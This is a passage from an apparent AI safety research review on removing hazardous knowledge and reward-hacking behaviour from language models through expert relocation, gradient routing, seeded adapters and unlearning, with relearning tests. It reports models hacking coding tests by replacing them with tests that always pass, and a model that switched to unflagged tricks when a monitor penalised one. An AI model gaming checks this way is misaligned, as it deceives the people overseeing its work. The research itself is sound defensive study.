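To remove what was left, they used an existing unlearning method called RMU. It scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text at one early layer and tries to preserve them on general text:

loss = |activation on hazardous text − c·u|² + α × |activation on general text − its original value|²

Here u is a fixed random direction of length 1, c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how strongly to protect general text. For Qwen3.5, c was 300 and α was 350.

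The clean-up accounts for much of the final result. The clean-up alone lowered the original Qwen3.5's biology accuracy to 41.6 per cent, compared with 32.4 per cent when it followed relocation and removal. Those two steps therefore contributed a further 9.2 points on this model, and between 1.5 and 14.9 points across all six cases. They also made the loss of knowledge last better under further fine-tuning.

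#### What does restoring the experts show?

Putting the added experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its biology accuracy from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in these experts rather than destroyed. The experts make a large difference to accuracy, but the 48.4-point rise doesn't measure how much knowledge moved into them.

Copying puts the same knowledge in two places. Even if relocation had achieved nothing, developers could damage the originals with the clean-up, and restoring the intact copies could bring much of the accuracy back. The clean-up also changed only three early layers. The experts in the later layers were unchanged from when the model scored 62.9 per cent, so they probably still held biology knowledge that the scrambled activations kept the model from using. Restoring the added experts gives hazardous text a way around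 some of the damage.

The difference in scores before the clean-up, when the other experts were still undamaged, is a better though rough measure of how much the model depended on the added experts. After relocation, Qwen3.5 scored 81.8 per cent with its added experts and 62.9 per cent without them, a gap of 18.9 points.

#### Neighbouring subjects

General ability fell only a little in most cases, but the loss was uneven. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, Qwen3.5's score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent after the biology removal and clean-up. Its score on the ten biology and health subjects fell from 86.9 to 66.9 per cent, while its score on the other subjects fell from 81.7 to 79.0 per cent.

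Relocation and removal caused most of this damage. On Intern-S2, the clean-up alone left the biology and health subjects at 85.8 per cent, compared with 68.2 after the full procedure. Choosing experts by how often they process hazardous biology probably selects experts used for biology in general, because hazardous and ordinary biology share many words and facts.

### Did it matter which experts were removed?

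As a control, Jin and colleagues removed eight randomly chosen original experts per layer from the relocated Intern-S2 and kept the added ones. Biology accuracy averaged 78.9 per cent over five random selections, close to the 79.4 per cent with every expert in place. Removing the added experts instead lowered it to 64.3 per cent, so the drop wasn't just the result of deleting eight experts per layer. MMLU accuracy was about 82 per cent in both cases.

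But random experts are an easy comparison, because eight out of 264 would usually process only a small share of biology text, while the added experts received most of it. A harder test would be to remove the eight experts in the original model that process the most biology text. This would show how much relocation helps beyond finding the right experts.

Another experiment on Intern-S2 left out parts of the training. All four versions started from the same copies and used the gradient mask:

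| Training | Biology with added experts | Biology without them | Difference | MMLU without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 | 82.3% |
| No activation mask | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 | 82.2% |
| No routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 | 83.6% |
| Gradient mask only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 | 83.3% |

The full method left the model with the least biology knowledge after removal, mainly because the whole model was already worse at biology before removal. Jin and colleagues take the result as evidence that the activation mask and the routing losses both help move knowledge out of the original experts. But removal took away slightly less with the full method (15.1 points) than with the gradient mask alone (15.8 points), so the extra training seems to have erased some knowledge without transferring more of it.

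Some of the gaps are also small. The 1.6 points credited to the activation mask could easily be chance, because the random removals varied by about 0.9 points and each version in the table comes from a single training run.

### Why a seed can't collect old knowledge

Gradient descent changes weights to reduce error, and moving knowledge that already works doesn't reduce error. In the earlier two-layer example, suppose the retained pathway already produces 0.8 of a behaviour when developers add a seeded module that produces 0.1. The remaining error is only 0.1. Both pathways grow by the same percentage until they add up to 1, at about 0.89 and 0.11. Deleting the module then leaves 89 per cent of the behaviour, nearly all of which was there before training began.

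A seeded module can therefore capture at most what the model learns after the module is added. Removing older knowledge requires weakening it in the part of the model that is kept. Even REX, which used full labels, two masks and two routing losses, needed an unlearning method for most of the removal.

Timing matters less if the behaviour is new. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B almost never cheated on the LeetCode problems, although it must already have been able to write a function that replaces the tests. Training mostly taught it to use that ability. The retained part may safely keep the knowledge needed for reward hacking if the module learns the tendency to do it. Hazardous biology knowledge is dangerous in itself, so it must not remain in the retained part.

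Ward and colleagues provide direct evidence that this is possible with labels. Their Qwen3-8B model could cheat at number puzzles in three ways, and a monitor flagged only one of them, replacing the test with one that always passes. Flagged attempts updated only a removable adapter, while all other attempts updated both that adapter and a second, permanent one. With both adapters attached, the model used the flagged trick on up to 38 per cent of puzzles. After the researchers took out the removable adapter, the model almost never cheated in any of the three ways. With that adapter removed and no opportunity to cheat, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

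When flagged attempts were penalized instead, the model learned to use one of the unflagged tricks on about 26 per cent of puzzles. The original weights stayed frozen throughout, so the adapters had to capture only newly learned behaviour.

### Are facts a fair stand-in for habits?

Facts may be unusually easy to assign to experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that many individual experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas. Some experts in deeper layers retrieve knowledge about a subject. Such an expert is a natural place to store knowledge of hazardous biology, and the subject's vocabulary helps the router select that expert when it is needed.

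Routing seems to depend less on how a model behaves than on what it is asked to do. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared the router's choices when models refused a harmful request and when they complied with it. In all three models tested, these choices were more alike than those for refusals of two different requests. When a prompt made a model refuse a task, routing changed by 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, on a scale where 0 means identical routing. Both changes were much smaller than the difference in routing between coding and translation.

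This is a problem for how REX chooses experts. If the router picks nearly the same experts for a hack and an honest answer to the same problem, subtracting the two frequencies leaves small differences that depend largely on chance or on details of wording.

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, looked for the components behind sycophancy. They used multiple-choice questions with and without a stated user opinion, and swapped activations between the two versions to see which components shifted the model's answer towards that opinion. They found five responsible experts in one model, six in another and none in Qwen1.5-MoE, which has shared experts that run on every token. All three models also had attention heads that contributed to sycophancy. REX doesn't copy attention layers or shared experts, so it would miss those parts.

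Steering tokens away from the experts associated with the user's opinion removed 23 to 41 per cent of the sycophancy and clearly damaged mathematical ability. Subtracting a sycophancy direction inside the responsible components, in proportion to its strength, removed 60 to 87 per cent with little damage to mathematical ability. Hassani and colleagues conclude that the behaviour depends more on what the components compute than on which experts the router chooses. They measured only the model's choice between two answers, so longer conversations might give a different result.

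However, some behaviours do have experts that developers can find by counting how often each expert runs. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) picked experts by comparing how often they ran on paired inputs that show opposite behaviours, a rule close to the one in REX. Switching these experts on or off, without retraining, changed how safe the model's answers were and how faithful they were to the source text. A small overall change in routing could still include a large change in a few experts.

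No one has reported using REX on reward hacking. A first step would be to count how often the router picks each expert on hacks and on honest answers to the same problems, then check whether the experts it picks more often for hacks are the same on new problems. If they aren't, copying the highest-scoring experts would give the module a poor start. An adapter seeded with a behaviour direction might do better, because it changes what the network computes and doesn't depend on the router picking different experts for hacks and honest answers.

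## Does specialization last as training continues?

A seeded module could take on the unwanted behaviour early in training and lose that role later. The closest evidence comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn several tasks in sequence. The main problem there is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network learned from earlier ones. When these networks are divided into experts, with a router choosing which experts process each input, the experts usually keep their roles only if developers protect them. Freezing an expert's weights doesn't help if the router stops choosing it.

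### Separation by freezing and masking

Some early methods guaranteed separation between tasks by freezing weights. Progressive networks, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2016, add a new column of layers for each task and freeze the earlier columns. The new column can still use the earlier columns' activations. PackNet (2018) fits several tasks into one network. After each task, it prunes the smallest weights, freezes the rest and trains the pruned ones on the next task. A stored mask records which weights belong to which task.

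Neither method forgets an earlier task, because later training can't change that task's weights. But someone has to label each input with its task so that the network uses the right column or mask. Nobody can do this in advance for a coding model, which may cheat on any problem. In MoE models, a router makes the choice instead, which creates another way to forget.

### Frozen experts can lose their inputs

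In *On Token's Dilemma*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The model learned eight tasks in sequence, including answering science questions, reading text in photographs and naming objects. For each new task, they added 16 small LoRA experts at each place they adapted, and new router rows to score those experts. They trained only the new experts and rows.

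The model forgot a lot even though all the old experts stayed frozen. By the end of training, its accuracy on a task averaged 16.7 percentage points lower than just after it had learned that task.

The cause is routing drift, a change in which inputs go to which experts. A token's route depends on how its scores for the old and new experts compare. In an invented example where each token goes only to its highest-scoring expert, a token from a science question scores 2.0 for its usual expert and 0.5 for a newly added one. Training on photographs of text then raises the new expert's score to 2.4. The token now goes to an expert that has never trained on science questions, even though nothing about the old expert has changed.

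To find out which training tokens cause this, Zhao and colleagues compared each token's highest score among the old experts with its highest score among the new ones. They then trained the model on science questions followed by text in photographs, using only some of the tokens in the second task:

| Type of token | Highest scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New | Clearly higher for new experts | Training on these alone taught the new task with little forgetting |
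| Old | Clearly higher for old experts | Leaving these out made little difference to learning or forgetting |
| Ambiguous | Similar for both | Training on these alone didn't teach the new task and still caused forgetting |

The new experts therefore learn little from ambiguous tokens, but training on these tokens still biases the router towards the new experts. Zhao and colleagues call this the token's dilemma. They argue that old tokens also contribute to drift, but this experiment doesn't support that, because leaving out old tokens didn't reduce forgetting.

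Their remedy measures how close the two scores are:

relative difference = |new score − old score| / (the larger of |new score| and |old score|)

During training, a token goes to the new experts only if their score exceeds the old experts' score by more than 20 per cent of the new score. If the old score is 2.0 and the new score is 2.3, the difference is 13 per cent and the token goes to the old experts. If the new score is 3.0, the difference is 33 per cent and the token goes to the new ones. Two extra losses train the router not to split a token between the groups and to use new experts when the old ones are hardly active.

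| Training method | Average final accuracy | Average change since learning each task |
|---|---|---|
| New experts, no protection | 49.7% | −16.7 points |
| With load balancing among the new experts | 50.8% | −15.4 points |
| With the rule for ambiguous tokens as well | 54.4% | −7.0 points |
| With both extra losses as well | 57.0% | −4.7 points |

The rule for ambiguous tokens accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting. Replaying a small set of stored examples from earlier tasks reduced the remaining loss to 1.6 points.

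The same rule would be harder to apply to a seeded expert. Hacks and honest answers share most of their code, so the developer would have to decide where to send many ambiguous tokens. Sending them to the seeded expert would teach it useful skills, while sending them to other experts would teach some of the hacking to the part of the network that is kept.

### Router drift and expert drift

In *SAME* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), all tasks share experts that keep training throughout, as a seeded module would. Xie and colleagues used the same type of model and a similar sequence of eight tasks to measure two kinds of change separately.

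One test measured the router's effect by keeping the experts and activations from the end of the first task and swapping in routers from later in training. Accuracy on the first task fell by 0.8 points with the router from the second task and by 2.1 points with the router from the seventh. The later routers' choices still overlapped with the original ones by 91 to 93 per cent, so even modest drift reduced accuracy.

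To measure the experts' effect, they froze the experts from each later stage and retrained only the router on the first task. Accuracy did not fully recover, and it tended to be lower with experts from later stages. The experts had therefore lost some of their ability on the first task, which retraining the router could not restore.

Changes to the experts probably did more damage to the first task. An unprotected model lost 11.9 points on science questions over the whole sequence, far more than the router swaps cost. But protecting the router still brought the largest improvement in average accuracy:

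| Protection | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.6% |
| Router | 61.3% |
| Router and experts | 65.9% |
| Router and experts, with temporary freezing | 66.8% |

A likely reason is that the router also determines which experts each new task changes. If it starts sending new tasks to an expert that handles science questions, training on those tasks overwrites what the expert learned. However, part of the 10.7-point gain may come from differences in setup, because the figure for the unprotected model is from an earlier publication.

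*SAME* protects both parts with a running record, C, of the inputs that each layer has received, similar to the matrix that CorDA uses. The router can learn freely in directions that earlier inputs rarely used, since this hardly affects their routing. In the other directions, the method adjusts the size of each update. For the experts, the update is

weight change = −learning rate × gradient × C⁻¹

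Suppose C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expert then takes steps one-ninth as large in the direction that earlier inputs used heavily. It can still learn, but mostly in ways that don't change its outputs on earlier inputs. The method also freezes experts that matter for earlier tasks but do little for the current one, and unfreezes them when the current task ends.

Some of the forgetting was superficial. After the second task, about 71 per cent of the unprotected model's correct answers to science questions counted as wrong only because it wrote "a" instead of "A". Accuracy recovered after the third task, in which many labels began with capital letters. Measured hacking could likewise drop because a model has started to write its hacks in a form that the test doesn't recognize.

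### Keeping a record of old routes

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning*, protect the routing directly. They trained image classifiers that learn new classes in batches and get a new expert for each batch. Their method, StaR-MoE, stores the average routing of each class once the model has learned it. If a class went 70 per cent to expert 1 and 30 per cent to expert 2, its target after a third expert arrives is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The penalty for departing from this target is

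0.7 × ln(0.7/p₁) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the router's current probabilities for the two old experts. If the router drifts to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the penalty is 0.36. It is zero if the routing hasn't changed. The old pictures are no longer available, so the method also stores the average and spread of each class's router inputs and draws artificial inputs from them. It gives more weight to layers whose routers receive larger gradients from the new task.

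On pictures from 200 classes split into ten batches, this raised final accuracy from 75.2 to 78.6 per cent. Adding a new kind of load-balancing penalty raised it to 79.4 per cent. On a harder set of pictures, the same two changes raised accuracy from 57.9 to 59.7 and then to 61.8 per cent.

The new penalty could help with seeding because it applies only to experts with above-average load. In a layer with many experts, leaving one idle adds very little to the load on each of the others, so the penalty would hardly push ordinary tokens towards an expert reserved for a rare behaviour.

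Developers could also use their pairs of hacks and honest answers to record how the router treats hacks, without labelling any of the model's attempts. However, this would preserve the routing only of hacks written before training, and the model's own hacks might look quite different.

### Should the router stop learning?

*Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to stop training the router at some point. In its model, one task arrives per round, drawn at random from a fixed set, and the router sends it to one linear expert. The router learns from a load-balancing penalty and a second penalty that is high when a task forces its expert to change a lot. All weights start at zero, so initialization favours no expert, and random noise in the router's scores spreads the tasks across experts at first.

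With more experts than tasks, each expert settles on one task and then stops changing. But if the router keeps learning, it gradually loses the ability to tell the experts apart. The speed depends on σ, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the tasks differ. Leaving out constant factors, Li and colleagues proved that the gap between the router's scores for experts on different tasks shrinks as follows:

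| Round | Gap between scores |
|---|---|
| M / (η × σ^0.25) | σ^0.75 |
| M / (η × σ^0.75) | σ^1.75 |

M is the number of experts and η is the router's learning rate. If σ is 0.01, the later round comes after ten times as much training, and the gap is 100 times smaller. The router then often picks the wrong expert.

The equations suggest why this happens. Once the experts stop changing, the penalty for changing them is zero, so only load balancing still affects the router, and it favours using all experts equally. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping the router's training while the gap is still large. In simulations with six tasks and 2,000 rounds, this brought the error close to zero, while the error swung widely in models whose routers kept learning. Tests with neural networks on small photographs gave similar results.

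The theory may not apply to ordinary pretraining, where routing settles early even though the router keeps learning. During pretraining, the mix of text usually changes less than it would between separate tasks. The theory is more relevant to RL after pretraining, when the data change suddenly and hacking may appear for the first time.

### When the network adapts to its routing

Even stable routing may contribute little if the rest of the network can adapt to any routing. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, found this in a 31-million-parameter language model where small gates controlled how much each token could use information from other tokens. In one version, the gates learned along with the rest of the model, and in another they were random and fixed.

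After 50,000 training steps, the learned gates were only slightly better than random ones. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 48.7 with learned gates, 49.8 with random gates, and 37.3 for a model without gates. Yet the gates were able to learn, since perplexity fell from 46.9 to 37.3 within 500 steps when Aquino-Michaels froze a finished model and trained only the gates.

Aquino-Michaels calls this effect routing absorption. The rest of the model adapts to whatever gates it has, so training the gates makes little difference. A possible reason is that the model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates. In a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates shrank as more of the 28 attention layers were free to adapt:

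| Attention layers that could adapt | Perplexity with learned gates | Perplexity with random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 17.4 |

Learned gates were still clearly better with eight adaptable layers, so the effect was only partial in this test.

In routing absorption, the rest of the network compensates for its routing, however good or bad the routing is. This differs from absorption in gradient routing, which helps keep a behaviour in one place.

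Routing absorption could help a developer who wants to impose a fixed route to a seeded expert, because the network may work nearly as well with that route as with a learned one. But a network can also come to depend on the particular arrangement it has adapted to. Aquino-Michaels froze two models, one trained with gates and one without, and trained new gates to pick each model's most important connections. The new gates were about equally accurate in both models. When all the other connections were cut, perplexity was 602 in the model trained with gates and 49 in the other. Some of this difference may come from replacing gradual gates with all-or-nothing ones. Deleting a module could do similar damage if the rest of the network has come to depend on it.

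### How a seeded module could lose its role

The seeded adapter that wassname tested has no router and runs on every token, so routing drift can't affect it, but it could still lose its role in other ways. wassname reported results only at the end of 30-step runs, which are too short to show whether this happens.

The module could gradually learn useful skills. Once a model can hack reliably, hacking produces little error to learn from, while difficult programming problems still produce plenty. A growing share of the module's updates would then come from ordinary programming, so the longer training lasted, the more useful skill deleting the module would remove. The shared experts in *SAME* changed in much the same way when new tasks overwrote their earlier abilities.

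The retained part could also learn the behaviour by another path. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reports that removing one direction from a model's activations almost eliminated misaligned behaviour, even in models trained on different data. But when the researchers trained a rank-one adapter to make a model misaligned, it learned a direction that barely overlapped with the first (cosine similarity 0.04). If a seed overlapped this little with the direction that hacking used, then by the linear calculation for adapters, the dedicated module would do only about 17 per cent of the learning when it competed with 32 random rows.

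Finally, the behaviour could change form, as it did when Wu and Tang's models switched to a new way of rewriting the tests. A seed based on the early form might fit the later one poorly.

Researchers could test whether the module stays specialized by removing it at several points during a long run and measuring both hacking and programming ability each time. They could also use the swapping method from *SAME* to attach an early copy of the module to a later version of the model. If the later copy adds much more programming ability than the early one, the module has probably begun to learn useful skills.

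### Freezing the module or the router

Developers could let a seeded module train until it has learned to hack and then freeze it. This would stop it from learning further useful skills, but also new kinds of hack. Freezing less rigidly might work better. In another test of *SAME*, average accuracy was 60.4 per cent when a fixed half of the experts was frozen, and 67.1 per cent when the method chose which experts to freeze based on their current use and past importance.

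A seeded adapter could follow a similar rule, training only when its inputs look like hacks. This requires a way to recognize hacks, and none of the directions that wassname computed without labels detected them well. The rule would also turn seeding into a form of gradient routing with imperfect labels.

For a seeded expert, developers could instead freeze the router. This prevents the router's weights from drifting, but it doesn't stop useful skills from entering the expert. It would also be difficult to choose when to freeze it. If developers freeze the router before hacking appears, its choices depend entirely on how well the seed matches the model's eventual hacks. If they freeze it much later, other experts may already have learned those hacks. Even with a frozen router, a token's route can change, because training elsewhere in the network changes the activations that the router scores.

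### Confining updates to a subspace

A more ambitious remedy would control where the network learns the behaviour at every training step. A 2026 forum comment suggested this in response to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a post about influencing which motives a model tries out during RL. Interpretability methods would first find a subspace, a set of activation directions linked to reward hacking or to changes in the model's character. During training, the part of each gradient inside that subspace would update a removable adapter, and the rest would update the model's ordinary weights.

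Suppose a layer has two activations, the subspace contains only the first, and the gradient at the layer's output is (0.5, 0.3). The adapter learns from (0.5, 0) and the ordinary weights learn from (0, 0.3). This resembles a mask in gradient routing, but every attempt gets the same split, so the attempts don't need labels. Unlike a seed, the split also applies throughout training.

The commenter also proposed tracking how much the adapter changes and which training environments cause the changes. If the adapter changed too much, developers could fix those environments and restart from an earlier version of the model, or they could delete the adapter at the end. As long as the adapter is large enough to learn the behaviour, there would be little pressure during training to learn it outside the subspace.

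A reply mentioned plans for related experiments on harmful traits, but no one appears to have published a test of the full proposal. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) supports part of it. The researchers derived a single direction from a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning the model only at right angles to that direction weakened a misaligned persona. The experiments covered one family of models, and some results came from a single run. They show that keeping updates at right angles to a direction can reduce a behaviour, but not that a separate adapter would learn it instead.

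The split would also send some useful learning to the adapter, since honest programming may rely on the same directions. Strict limits on updates can hurt performance for other reasons too. When Xie and colleagues replaced the flexible scaling in *SAME* with a strict projection, average accuracy fell from 67.1 to 61.7 per cent. Their projection was meant to protect earlier tasks rather than isolate a behaviour, so the drop in accuracy could be different here.

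A fixed subspace would not guarantee separation either. If training found a direction outside the subspace, as the rank-one adapter very nearly did with misalignment, the ordinary weights would learn the behaviour. Layers can also pass information into the subspace. In the toy example, the ordinary weights can still change the second activation, and if the next layer adds it to the first, that change enters the subspace.

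The optimizer can break the separation even within one layer. Suppose the subspace is the direction (2, 1) and the remaining gradient is (1, −2), which is at right angles to it. Adam's first step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it moves the weights along (1, −1), which is not at right angles to (2, 1). Developers would therefore have to remove the unwanted part from Adam's final update, not just from the gradient.

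## Does the behaviour come back after the module is removed?

A model that rarely cheats just after developers remove a module may need only a little more training to start again. Developers often keep training a model after removing a module, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. In the available tests, models that had a module trained with gradient masks removed held up under fine-tuning about as well as models never trained on the unwanted data. Fine-tuning undid ordinary unlearning much faster. No one seems to have tested this on a seeded module.

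### Absent or only blocked?

A low test score can hide a behaviour, as a hypothetical two-layer pathway with weights a and b shows. Its output is a × b, and the target output on examples of the behaviour is 1. In a model that never learned the behaviour, both weights are 0.01. A second model learned it fully, and an unlearning method then set b to 0 but left a at 1. Both models now output almost zero, so a behavioural test can't tell them apart.

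Training on the behaviour can, because the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b·e and db/dt = a·e

where e is the remaining error. Both weights in the first model are tiny, so it hardly moves for a long time. It needs 5.7 units of time to reach an output of 0.9. In the second model, the large a makes b grow quickly from the start, and the output reaches 0.9 after 1.5 units.

In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune a model on the behaviour they removed and measure how fast the behaviour returns.

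### What to compare it with

Any working model can learn a behaviour from further training, so without a control, the behaviour's return is weak evidence that the removal failed. The best control is a model trained the same way but without the unwanted data. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for image generators, training each model for 50 steps on 20 examples. The models that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits then produced less of it than the control did. On celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced more of the removed content than the control, so some of the removed information was still in those models.

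*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when methods start from different scores. In the REX experiments, for example, Jin and colleagues used an unlearning method called NPO on Qwen3.5, which lowered its score on hazardous biology from 83.2 to 76.4 per cent. The score was 76.0 after fine-tuning. NPO had removed very little to begin with, so the stable score is not good evidence that its unlearning lasts. A fairer comparison would save several versions of each model during unlearning and use versions with equal scores.

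Damage to the model from unlearning can also make relearning results misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearning method left a 7-billion-parameter model with a general accuracy of only 26.3 per cent. The relearning test raised that to 54.5 per cent and also raised the score on the unwanted subject. Most of this improvement probably came from repairing a broken model, not from recovering hidden knowledge. Researchers therefore need to track general ability throughout the test.

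### Modules trained with masks

Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning test on their Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the weights on equal parts biology and other text until each model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. For comparison, they also tested RMU, the unlearning method that REX uses for its clean-up.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
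| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles. The masked model needed two-thirds of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. For the first 150 steps, the masked model was worse at biology than the strictly filtered model.

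Masking had made the model slightly worse at everything, which could have slowed relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were as weak on general text as the masked model. Late in fine-tuning, the masked model performed about the same as the weakly filtered checkpoint. General weakness may therefore explain the masked model's small lead over weak filtering, but it does not explain the large gap between the masked model and RMU.

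Roland and colleagues asked how much a small, fixed amount of data could bring back. On their children's stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means as good as an ordinary model:

| Method | After removal | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a frozen core | 0.69 | 0.77 |
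| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. In the 800-million-parameter models, where the unwanted subjects included virology and cybersecurity, GRAM again resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt did not.

Larger models recovered less, but the test was also weaker for them. Roland and colleagues always used about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly 22 per cent of the subject's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2 per cent for the largest. They note that an attacker with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model.

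When masks kept the topic batches from updating the core at all, fine-tuning raised scores on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.78. When every topic batch could update the core, fine-tuning raised them from 0.89 to 0.97, almost the level of an ordinary model. A seeded module trains under the second condition, since nothing stops the retained part of the network from learning. Seeding also lacks the labels GRAM used to choose which module to run.

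### Remove the module last

REX starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, so more of it can return. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out the life-science material. They compared three orders of work:

1. Clean up the original model with RMU, then fine-tune it.
2. Relocate the knowledge, remove the added experts, clean up, then fine-tune.
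3. Do the same, but put the experts back before fine-tuning and remove them again afterwards.

The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology before and after fine-tuning, with the experts absent at both points:

| Order of work | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up only | 41.6% → 78.8% | 33.3% → 81.0% | 48.5% → 71.5% |
| Experts removed before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
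| Experts attached during fine-tuning | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Before the clean-up, Qwen3.5 without its added experts scored 62.9 per cent and Intern-S2 scored 64.3 (second row). Fine-tuning brought both back to almost exactly those scores. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone the clean-up but not the removal of the experts, although Gemma recovered less.

Keeping the experts attached during fine-tuning helped further. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which sends text related to the unwanted subject to the added experts, so what the model learns from that text is removed with them. The shared error may also explain it. With its experts attached, the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 already scored 80.8 per cent, so repairing the damaged route through the rest of the network would have done little to reduce the error. This explanation is plausible because the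 fine-tuning data contained little biology, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

The order of results was the same for cybersecurity, though the last two rows differed by only 1.7 points for Gemma. Removing the experts later reduced general knowledge only slightly. Qwen3.5 scored 78.7 per cent on MMLU, compared with 79.4 per cent when the experts were removed first.

Developers should therefore finish their own training before they remove a module. This order can't protect a released model from its users, because the module is gone by then and any further fine-tuning resembles the case in the second row. Waiting could also mean that removing a seeded adapter takes away more useful skills, because the adapter may keep learning them unless developers freeze it first.

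### When other parts compensate

Some recovery happens without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport a person plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. When they did this at middle layers, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the resulting drop in the score of the model's preferred answer. If a layer had contributed 10 points to that score, removing it would have lowered the score by only about 3.

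Part of this compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so it had not learned to compensate from dropout.

The effect also appears when smaller units are removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from a 1-billion-parameter model and tested it on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly made up for the loss of many later heads, including some in the final layer. No attention or MLP layer follows the final layer, so part of the repair must come from elsewhere, such as the step that rescales activations before the output.

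*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from components that were already counteracting the module in the intact model. Suppose a module adds 3 to the score for hacking, and another component responds to the module by subtracting 1. Deleting the module also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. The drop understates what the module did, even though nothing has taken over its job.

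A true backup is more worrying, because it can produce the behaviour by itself. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. These heads help complete a sentence with the right name when three main heads are removed. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from the others, scoring 0.60 where chance is 0.50. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

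A backup may look unimportant while the module is attached, so developers who want to know whether hacking has leaked into the retained part should examine that part with the module removed. The 19.5 per cent hacking rate in the seeding experiment was measured after ablation, so it includes any compensation by a backup. None of these studies tested an added adapter, so nobody knows how large the effect would be with one.

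### When useful abilities depend on the module

Deleting a module can also damage abilities the model should keep. In the early gradient routing experiment on virology, removing the module at first hurt performance on general text more than on biology, because the rest of the model had come to depend on it.

Suppose the correct output on an ordinary example is 1 and the module supplies 0.3 of it. The retained part then learns to supply only 0.7, so the output falls to 0.7 after ablation. If the developers switch the module off for half of the ordinary examples during training, the output on that half is 0.3 too low, so the retained part's contribution grows. The total then exceeds 1 on the other half, where the module is still on, and training reduces the module's contribution. Both errors reach zero only when the retained part supplies 1 and the module supplies 0. The module can still contribute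 to the unwanted behaviour because it stays on for examples of that behaviour.

Switching the module off for a small share of ordinary text may be enough. In their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues switched it off for only a tenth of the text outside biology. When Roland and colleagues kept the modules off for all general text, the core scored 0.98 on its own and 0.87 with a module attached. Developers who are certain they will delete the module can keep it off for most ordinary data. Those who also want to use the full model need to train with the module on for some of that data and off for the rest.

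In reinforcement learning, it is harder to say which attempts are ordinary, because the model may cheat on any problem. Developers could instead lock the tests on some problems, so that cheating could not earn a reward, and detach the module on those problems. Nobody would then have to label the attempts. Ward and colleagues gave their permanent adapter similar practice on problems without a loophole. Adding such practice to seeding would probably help the retained part learn to program, but the experiment would no longer test the effect of the starting weights alone.

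### A relearning test for the seeded adapter

The published account of the seeding experiment gives the rates of hacking and solving just after ablation, with no relearning test. A suitable one would continue the same reinforcement learning:

1. Reset the dedicated half to its starting weights, then merge both halves into the model's fixed weights.
2. Attach a fresh adapter with an ordinary random start.
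3. Resume training with the loophole open and measure hacking on separate test problems every few steps.
4. Repeat this with the control models.

The fresh adapter is important because, if the reset half could train again, its seed might give hacking a second head start. A fast return of hacking would then be weak evidence about the retained half.

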